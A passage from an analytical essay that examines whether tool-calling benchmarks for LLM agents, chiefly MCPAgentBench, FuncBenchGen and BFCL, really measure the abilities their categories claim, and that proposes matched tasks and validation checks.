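| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4 | 61.3 | 21.6 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
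| Claude 3.7 | 67.6 | 58.3 | 13.5 | 71.4 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.2 | 53.8 | 17.4 | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| Average | 78.7 | 73.1 | 31.4 | 84.2 | 74.2 |

He et al. conclude that dependencies and ordering make tasks harder. Nine of the ten models chose tools better on simple parallel tasks than on serial ones, and all ten answered the parallel tasks more accurately. The gap in tool choice averaged 5.6 points, but it was under 5 points for six models and between 9 and 13 for the other four.

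The wording of the request mattered far more. The simple and hard parallel tasks have the same reference calls, yet average exact match fell by 47 points when the request became indirect. A benchmark designer could therefore reverse the ranking by writing vaguer parallel requests. Some of the hard requests are also ambiguous. For example, one simple request asks for hotel reviews from Priceline, while the hard version mentions only "a major U.S. hotel aggregator". A model could be marked wrong for choosing another company that fits that description.

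The parallel and serial tasks use different combinations of tools, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pattern either. He et al. don't compare the two patterns at each length. Some serial tasks also include calls that don't need the results of earlier ones. In one three-call task, an agent finds an Ed Sheeran song, gets its details and downloads its lyrics. The last call needs the track number, which the user has already included in the request.

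*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) criticises the main test because the model predicts all its calls at once, which isn't how modern agents work. The paper also tests two Claude models as agents that can see each result before making the next call. Claude 4's exact match rose by 4.6 points on simple parallel tasks but only 0.8 on serial ones. This is surprising, since seeing earlier results should help most when later calls depend on them. However, exact match checks only the choice of tools, and accuracy rose slightly more on serial tasks.

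### Longer tasks in TRAJECT-Bench

In the plots by He and colleagues, every model did worse as the number of tools grew. Claude 4 and DeepSeek held up best, while o4-mini and Kimi K2 dropped sharply beyond seven tools. The plots separate simple from hard requests. Only parallel tasks are divided this way, so the plots apparently show the effect of adding independent calls. If so, adding calls can make a task harder even when no call depends on another.

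The steepest drop came between three and five tools, which He and colleagues call the main bottleneck. But the simple baseline, which assumes a constant error rate per call, also predicts that the earliest drop will be the largest. At 95% success per call, the score falls from 86% with three calls to 77% with five, then to 70% with seven. The steep early drop alone therefore does not show that tasks of this length pose a special problem. The collapse beyond seven tools is harder to explain with a constant error rate.

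### Are chains easier than branching graphs?

Results from FuncBenchGen seem to contradict the idea that serial tasks are harder. Among the benchmark's graphs with ten calls, GPT-5 did slightly better on the deepest ones, which are close to a single chain, than on somewhat shallower ones. Maekawa and colleagues conclude that more sequential tasks are easier.

MCPAgentBench and FuncBenchGen compare different things, though. In MCPAgentBench, an agent has finished a parallel task once both calls have returned. FuncBenchGen has no tasks like this, because every graph ends in a single target value, so the branches have to join. Perhaps its branching graphs are hard because the agent has to combine results.

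The stars are evidence against this. In a ten-call star, the last call combines nine results, the most possible with ten calls, and GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of these tasks. The deepest graphs may involve merging too. FuncBenchGen adds up to twice as many random arrows as there are required functions, so a call late in a chain might need several earlier results. Maekawa and colleagues don't report the number of arrows at each depth, but someone could use their public code to regenerate the graphs and count the arrows.

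GPT-5's errors suggest another explanation. In about 80% of its invalid calls, it used a variable whose value it had not yet obtained. In a star, nine functions need only the values in the request, so this mistake is hard to make on them. In a simple chain, each function needs only one earlier result, so the agent can't have just some of the results it needs. In the graphs between these extremes, a function might have two of its three inputs ready, and the agent may call it before the third is. This would fit the results, but Maekawa and colleagues don't break the errors down by depth.

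So the benchmarks disagree less than they first appear to. The star is FuncBenchGen's closest match to a parallel task, and it was by far the easiest shape. The main uncertainty is whether mixed tasks are harder than chains of the same size, and GPT-5's improvement on the deepest graphs is too small to settle that.

TaskBench's results, now dated, fit a ranking by difficulty even less well. In its Hugging Face domain, GPT-4 had a node F1 of 84 on single tasks, 81 on chains and 83 on branching graphs. GPT-3.5 scored only 57 on single tasks, but 73 on chains and 74 on graphs. In Shen and colleagues' main comparison of ten models across three domains, models scored lower on single tasks than on chains in 19 of 30 cases.

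The scoring method probably explains part of this. A model that adds one unnecessary tool gets an F1 of 0.67 on a single-tool task but 0.89 on a four-tool chain, so the same mistake makes single-tool tasks look harder.

### Tasks that differ only in their dependencies

To separate pattern from length, a designer needs matched tasks with the same tools and the same number of calls. Here are two versions of a request, with Oslo's forecast fixed at 9 degrees:

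- **Parallel:** "How warm will Oslo be tomorrow? And book me a train to Rome."
- **Serial:** "Book me a train to Rome if Oslo will be colder than 15 degrees tomorrow, and to Oslo otherwise."

Both versions of the task require a forecast for Oslo and a booking to Rome, with identical arguments, and differ only in whether one call depends on the other. To catch agents that guess, the designer can raise the forecast to 20 degrees in half of the pairs and, in those pairs, change the parallel version's destination to Oslo.

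The same idea works for larger graphs if the designer replaces each dependency with a value in the request. For a chain of four functions like those in FuncBenchGen, the user supplies only the first input in the serial version and all four inputs in the parallel version, including the three values that the chain would have produced. The agent makes the same calls and gets the same results in both versions. The designer can create mixed versions by supplying only some of those three values.

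This can also test merging. If every function takes three inputs in every version, the agent always has to combine three values, and the versions differ only in whether those values come from the user or from earlier calls. The parallel requests would contain more numbers, so the designer should add irrelevant numbers to the other requests to keep the lengths similar.

The tasks should also vary in length. Suppose each call succeeds 95% of the time, and using an earlier result adds a separate 3% risk of error. A parallel task with *n* calls would succeed with probability 0.95ⁿ, and a chain with probability 0.95ⁿ × 0.97ⁿ⁻¹. With two calls, the scores would be 90% and 88%, a gap few benchmarks could detect. With eight calls, they would be 66% and 54%. Two-call tasks, which MCPAgentBench uses for its parallel and serial categories, are therefore poorly suited to testing whether the pattern of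 calls affects difficulty.

Matching reduces the number of tasks needed, because an unusually difficult tool affects both versions. If the true gap is 10 points and the two versions give different outcomes in a quarter of pairs, about 190 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. With unrelated tasks and success rates around 70%, the same chance would require about 330 tasks in each category. MCPAgentBench has 40 tasks in each category across both domains.

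The designer should score the calls regardless of their schedule. Otherwise, the experiment would measure how the models schedule calls instead of how difficult the tasks are.

To find out which tasks will fail most often in a real product, a developer would do better to test a large sample of the product's own requests. A matched experiment wouldn't show this, because matching deliberately removes differences between tasks. In a booking system, for example, dependent calls may involve obscure codes and badly documented tools.

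## Does each category test the ability it is said to test?

Suppose an agent solves 75% of a benchmark's parallel tasks and 50% of its serial ones, and a matched experiment confirms that the dependency between calls causes the gap. The developer still wouldn't know what to fix, because the agent may have lost the first call's result, issued the second call too early or misread the second tool's description.

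Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. It is low if agents with the ability often fail for some other reason, or if agents without the ability often pass. In MCPAgentBench, Liu and colleagues pair three of the four categories with abilities, but not the fourth, multi-tool tasks. No category isolates planning, because the descriptions of the parallel and serial categories both mention it, and readers could easily take multi-tool tasks as a test of it too.

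### Four categories and four abilities

Variations on the train request show how a score and an ability can come apart.

| Category | Ability | A failure despite the ability | A success without the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Choosing a tool | The agent picks the forecast tool but writes "tomorrow" where the tool requires a date | Only one tool on the list has anything to do with weather |
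| Parallel | Breaking a request down | The agent requests forecasts for Oslo and Rome, but for today | The user spells out each call |
| Serial | Keeping track of state | The agent remembers that it chose Rome, but the booking tool needs a station code and its description doesn't mention this | The agent already knows the value that the first call returns |
| Mixed | Planning | The agent makes the right calls in a sensible order but overlooks the user's 100-euro limit | The agent repeats a sequence it learned in training |

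BFCL allows a rough check of the first pair, because only its Multiple tasks require a choice of function. In results from Popescu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 95.5% on Simple tasks and 96.0% on Multiple tasks, so most of its mistakes on single calls are probably in the arguments rather than the choice of function. However, the two categories contain different requests, and Multiple tasks offer at most four functions. Choosing the right function could matter more with MCPAgentBench's lists of 20.

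Output format can matter more than either. Before training in function calling, Llama-3.2-3B got 0.3% of its calls right on API-Bank, but the scoring software could read only 0.3% of its outputs. The same model matched the reference functions on NESTful with an F1 score of 0.91, so it could clearly choose functions. After training, the software could read 99.7% of its API-Bank outputs, and 68.5% of its calls were right.

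An agent can fail a serial task because its tools no longer report the state it needs to track. In Wang's interface experiments, some agents lost their progress partway through a job. When the interface preserved that progress after the running process had lost it, the agents' recovery rate rose from 0% to 100%.

A model can fail a mixed task for reasons other than bad planning. FuncBenchGen reports two different failures by GPT-5 on tasks of the same size. In one, GPT-5 never called two of the required functions and twice tried the final function with unrelated values. In the other, it had obtained the value it needed but used one from a distractor instead. The first looks like a planning error and the second like a failure to keep track of values, but both count as wrong answers.

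Scoring errors can also make an agent's scores differ between categories when its ability does not. The audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues gives overall error rates, which don't show whether the errors fall evenly across call patterns. Suppose an agent completes 80% of both single and mixed tasks, but the checker wrongly rejects 5% of its correct single runs and 25% of its correct mixed runs, perhaps because long tasks have more valid solutions. The published scores would then be 76% for single tasks and 60% for mixed tasks.

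### Three scores of zero

On MCPAgentBench's parallel tasks, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini made the right calls in 56% to 85% of attempts, depending on the model and domain, but all three scored 0 when the schedule of the calls also counted. Liu and colleagues infer that these models are poor at using tools in parallel.

In 337 of 480 attempts, the three models made exactly the two independent calls that the task needed, so trouble breaking requests down can't explain the zeros. But they never made both calls in the same step. If they had even a 1% chance of doing so on each attempt, the probability of seeing no cases in 337 attempts would be only about 3%. They also made one call at a time in all 308 of their correct runs on serial tasks.

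DeepSeek V3.2 also usually made one call at a time, but it issued both calls together in 29 of its 105 correct parallel runs. Such exceptions are likely if a model merely tends to make one call at a time, but impossible if the software prevents it from issuing calls together.

MCPAgentBench runs on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. According to its documentation, AutoGen runs all the calls in a response concurrently, and developers who want to prevent parallel calls must set `parallel_tool_calls` to false in the component that connects to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on parallel tasks didn't drop when scoring took the schedule of calls into account, so the harness could evidently record simultaneous calls. But developers choose this setting separately for each connection, and MCPAgentBench doesn't report which settings it used.

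OpenAI's documentation suggests a different restriction for two of the models, o3 and o4-mini. These are reasoning models, which write out a long internal chain of thought before they respond. A comment in the sample code of the guide *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (2025) describes multiple function calls as "currently not supported by reasoning models". In the guide's main example, o4-mini looks up the identifiers of nine Olympic cities and runs nine web searches. It makes all 18 calls one at a time, although no lookup needs another's result. The log of a second example is ambiguous. It lists four lookups in a row under one entry for reasoning, which could be four calls in one response or four responses of which only the first included reasoning.

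Microsoft, which also sells access to these models, has published conflicting information. Its announcement *o3 and o4 mini unlock enterprise agent workflows* says that both models support parallel tool calling, but a Microsoft feature table marks it as unavailable for all eight reasoning models listed.

Tests by users support the table. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What models support parallel_tool_calls, and when to use it?*, a user turned on `parallel_tool_calls` for o4-mini, and OpenAI's server rejected the request because the model didn't support the setting. Another user, in *O3-mini API with tools only ever returns 1 tool no matter prompt*, found that OpenAI gives gpt-4.1-mini, but not o4-mini, an extra internal tool for grouping calls. If the server behaved the same way during the benchmark, MCPAgentBench can't have been sending the setting to o4-mini, because every request would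 have failed.

So o4-mini probably scored zero because it could not make parallel calls. The same is likely true of o3, though the only evidence for that is documentation. GPT-5's result needs another explanation. Microsoft lists the model as supporting parallel calls except when reasoning effort is set to "minimal", and OpenAI's current guide also describes parallel calls for supported models from GPT-5 onwards. The minimal setting is an unlikely cause, since Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor token efficiency to its "excessive" thinking. GPT-5 also made parallel calls in the *Gaia2* experiment.

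The remaining explanations are a setting in the harness or a strong preference for making one call at a time under the benchmark's instructions. Neither would mean that GPT-5 can't make parallel calls. To tell which it was, a developer could check the settings in the benchmark's public code, rerun GPT-5 with parallel calls explicitly enabled, and then add an instruction to group independent calls. If the zero disappeared only after the instruction was added, it would reflect default behavior that the developer can change by adding a sentence to the prompt.

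### Restating what the agent already knows

Researchers can test an ability more directly by intervening than by relying on a score. They change the ability, or the need for it, and check which scores change. If serial tasks test how well an agent keeps track of state, helping the agent do this should raise its scores on serial tasks more than on parallel ones.

Maekawa and colleagues gave agents that kind of help in FuncBenchGen by changing what the functions return. A function normally returns one value, but the modified version also returned a list of every value the agent had obtained so far, including any wrong ones. The list contained nothing new, so any improvement had to come from making old information easier to use.

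On tasks with five required calls and up to 40 connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The settings imply 80 tasks in each condition, so GPT-5 solved 65 instead of 50, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Most other models improved too. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 changed little, and Maekawa and colleagues suggest that these two may struggle to use the extra context.

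If the tasks test the named ability, the list should help most with deep graphs and least with stars, in which every call but the last uses only values from the request. Maekawa and colleagues don't report the gain by depth, but their other results allow an estimate. Twenty of the 80 tasks should be stars, and GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of stars with ten calls. If it did at least as well on stars with five, it had already solved about 18 of the 20 without the list, so stars could account for only about two of the 15 extra successes. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the other graphs, as predicted.

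It is less clear that the ability is memory. Judging by its invalid calls, GPT-5 called functions too early more often than it mixed up known values. The list would help with both problems, because it also shows the agent which values it has. Another version could list only the names of the known variables. If that helped as much as the full list, the main problem would be the order of calls, not forgotten values.

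### Training a model to break tasks down

Xu and colleagues developed D-CORE to improve how models split tasks into parts. They noticed that Qwen3 models reasoned at length in multi-turn conversations but rarely split the task. When they joined simple requests into longer ones, accuracy fell as the number of parts grew. It rose again when they prompted the model to work through explicit subtasks.

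They then trained this behaviour into the models in two stages:

1. The model received a request together with its reference calls, split it into subtasks and solved each one separately. Software joined the pieces into a single worked solution, and the model trained on 40,000 of these.
2. The model practised on 5,000 requests with reinforcement learning. The first stage had made its attempts so alike that there was often no better attempt to reward, so Xu and colleagues added a bonus that encouraged varied reasoning.

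The table shows accuracy before and after both stages. BFCL's "non-live" tasks come from the benchmark's designers, not from users.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After | Change | Qwen3-14B before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL single-turn, non-live | 88.8 | 86.4 | −2.4 | 88.2 | 87.2 | −1.0 |
| BFCL single-turn, live | 78.5 | 82.2 | +3.7 | 80.0 | 82.9 | +2.9 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 33.0 | 63.8 | +30.8 | 36.6 | 67.4 | +30.8 |
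| τ-bench | 29.0 | 47.6 | +18.6 | 33.6 | 51.3 | +17.7 |

If parallel tasks test decomposition, as Liu and colleagues propose, this training should have raised parallel scores. The score on BFCL's non-live set, which includes its Parallel and Parallel Multiple tasks, fell slightly for both models. The large gains were in conversations, which BFCL doesn't sort by call pattern. These results are evidence against the proposal, but they aren't decisive. The models had little room to improve on the non-live set, and a loss on other tasks could have offset a gain on parallel tasks in the combined score. BFCL's parallel requests may also be too easy to break down, since a request for "Taylor Swift and Maroon 5" already lists the two artists that need separate calls.

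Other results support the idea that decomposition caused the gains in conversations. The first stage alone raised the smaller model's multi-turn score from 33.0% to 57.5%, but reinforcement learning without it lowered the score to 26.8%. The share of multi-turn errors that Xu and colleagues attribute to long but unproductive reasoning fell from 45% to 6%.

But some of the training requests came from a dataset of multi-turn conversations, so the model also got practice with the multi-turn format. A stricter control would be to train a second copy of the model on the same requests and calls without splitting them into subtasks.

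### Giving a model more computation

Popescu and colleagues changed how much computation a model does before it writes each token. They compared ordinary and looped versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B. Both versions had the same function-calling training. The table shows their BFCL scores, with the looped versions making eight passes through the repeated layers.

| Category | Calls needed | Llama, ordinary | Llama, looped | Change | OLMo, ordinary | OLMo, looped | Change |
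|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | 29.8 | 43.5 | +13.7 | 59.2 | 55.0 | −4.2 |
| Multiple | One | 28.5 | 40.5 | +12.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 | +8.0 |
| Parallel | Several | 14.0 | 31.0 | +17.0 | 14.5 | 26.5 | +12.0 |
| Parallel Multiple | Several | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 | +2.0 |

Popescu and colleagues conclude that looping mainly helps a model coordinate several calls. Parallel scores rose more than those in any other category for both models, which fits this conclusion. But Parallel Multiple tasks also need several calls, and their scores improved less than those on Multiple tasks, which need one. Llama also improved by almost 14 points on Simple tasks, which require no coordination.

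The low starting scores may be part of the reason. A model that usually gets a single call wrong will rarely get several right, however well it coordinates them. On API-Bank, where most tasks in this experiment needed one call, Llama gained only 1.6 points and OLMo lost 3.1. These results fit the conclusion, but they make Llama's gain on BFCL's Simple tasks harder to explain.

Popescu and colleagues also varied the number of passes in the same trained model, so differences in training can't explain the results. Success on NESTful's dependent calls rose with the number of passes for the looped Llama and for the two Ouro models, which were designed with loops from the start. One task was to find the highest power of two that divides 100 and then calculate a power of two from the result. After one pass, the output was malformed. After two, the calls were in the wrong order and were followed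 by a call to a nonexistent function. After three, the output was correct.

Extra passes fixed the format, the choice of functions and the order together. In another example, they fixed only the dependency. With two passes the model made the correct first call and stopped, and with three it added the second call, using the first one's result. Popescu and colleagues don't present these examples as typical. Looping is less targeted than restating values or training decomposition, because nobody knows in advance which ability an extra pass will improve.

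### A validation procedure

Five checks would better support a designer's claim that a category tests a particular ability, but MCPAgentBench reports none of them. In the experiment closest to these checks, Liu and colleagues varied the number of tools available to three models, but they reported overall scores rather than scores for each category.

The first check concerns the labels. Two people should read each request and its tool descriptions, without seeing the reference solution, and independently mark each pair of calls as having a data dependency, an order dependency or neither. The designer should then report how often they agree, adjusted for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

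κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 85% of the pairs in the serial category, but each marks 80% as data dependencies and the rest as order dependencies. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so κ is only 0.53. This check is unnecessary for FuncBenchGen because its program creates the graph before the functions. The experts' independent solutions for TAE-Bench would be a good basis for measuring agreement.

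Next, the designer should compare scores on matched tasks that differ only in whether one call depends on another's result. If agents do no better without the dependency, the serial score isn't measuring how well they pass results along. Maekawa and colleagues' comparison of graph depths comes close to this check, but it doesn't isolate the dependency because the graph's width changes too.

The third check tests each call alone. The agent receives the correct results of all earlier calls and has to make only the next one. If an agent tested this way gets each call in a two-call task right 90% of the time, it should complete about 81% of the tasks. If it completes only 60%, the 21-point gap reflects something about doing the calls together. If it completes 80%, the category mostly measures how hard the individual calls are. Xu and colleagues came close to this check when they built longer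 requests from simple ones.

The fourth is to vary the harness by running the same tasks with parallel calls allowed and forbidden, at different levels of reasoning effort, and with more and less detailed tool descriptions. FuncBenchGen has the most evidence of this kind. Besides restating values, Maekawa and colleagues lowered GPT-5's reasoning effort from its default to "minimal". At minimal effort, it solved fewer than 20% of five-call tasks whenever there were distractors, compared with 72.5% overall at the default. Wang's experiments vary the interface in a similar way, though not to validate call categories. BFCL's multi-turn categories change the task's conditions more than the harness.

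Finally, the designer should correlate scores within and across categories. If serial tasks measure one distinct ability, models' scores on one set of serial tasks should predict their scores on another serial set better than their scores on parallel tasks.

In an early study, *Advancing Agentic Systems*, Gabriel, Ahmad and Jeyakumar (2024) tested one agent system, now obsolete, on about 50 sequential and 50 parallel tasks. They concluded that the structure of the agent's plan mattered more on sequential tasks and the choice of tools more on parallel ones. However, the correlation between answer quality and the plan's similarity to the reference graph was 0.47 on sequential tasks and 0.38 on parallel ones, and with so few tasks that difference could easily be chance.

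MCPAgentBench's published scores are enough to run the fifth check, because each category has separate daily and professional tasks. The table shows the correlations across the eleven models, calculated from the score that ignores the schedule.

| | Professional parallel | Professional serial | Professional multi-tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily parallel | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Daily serial | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
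| Daily multi-tool | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The parallel and serial categories test the abilities they are said to test. For example, a model's score on daily serial tasks predicts its score on professional serial tasks well, but predicts its score on professional parallel tasks poorly. The multi-tool category does not test a distinct ability in the same way, since scores on daily multi-tool tasks are more closely related to scores on professional serial tasks than to scores on professional multi-tool tasks. These results show no sign that multi-tool tasks measure a separate planning ability, although eleven models are too few to rule one out.

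The separation between parallel and serial tasks also depends heavily on one model. Without Qwen3-235B Thinking, the correlations within the two categories are still about 0.77, but those between them rise from 0.16 and 0.38 to 0.52 and 0.64. That model made the right calls in 40% of its attempts at daily serial tasks but followed the schedule in fewer than 9%, so it usually made both calls in one step even when they were correct. If it did the same in the runs it failed, its low serial score may come from writing the second call too early, before it had any result to keep track of. Checking the logs of those runs for invented values in the second calls would test this.
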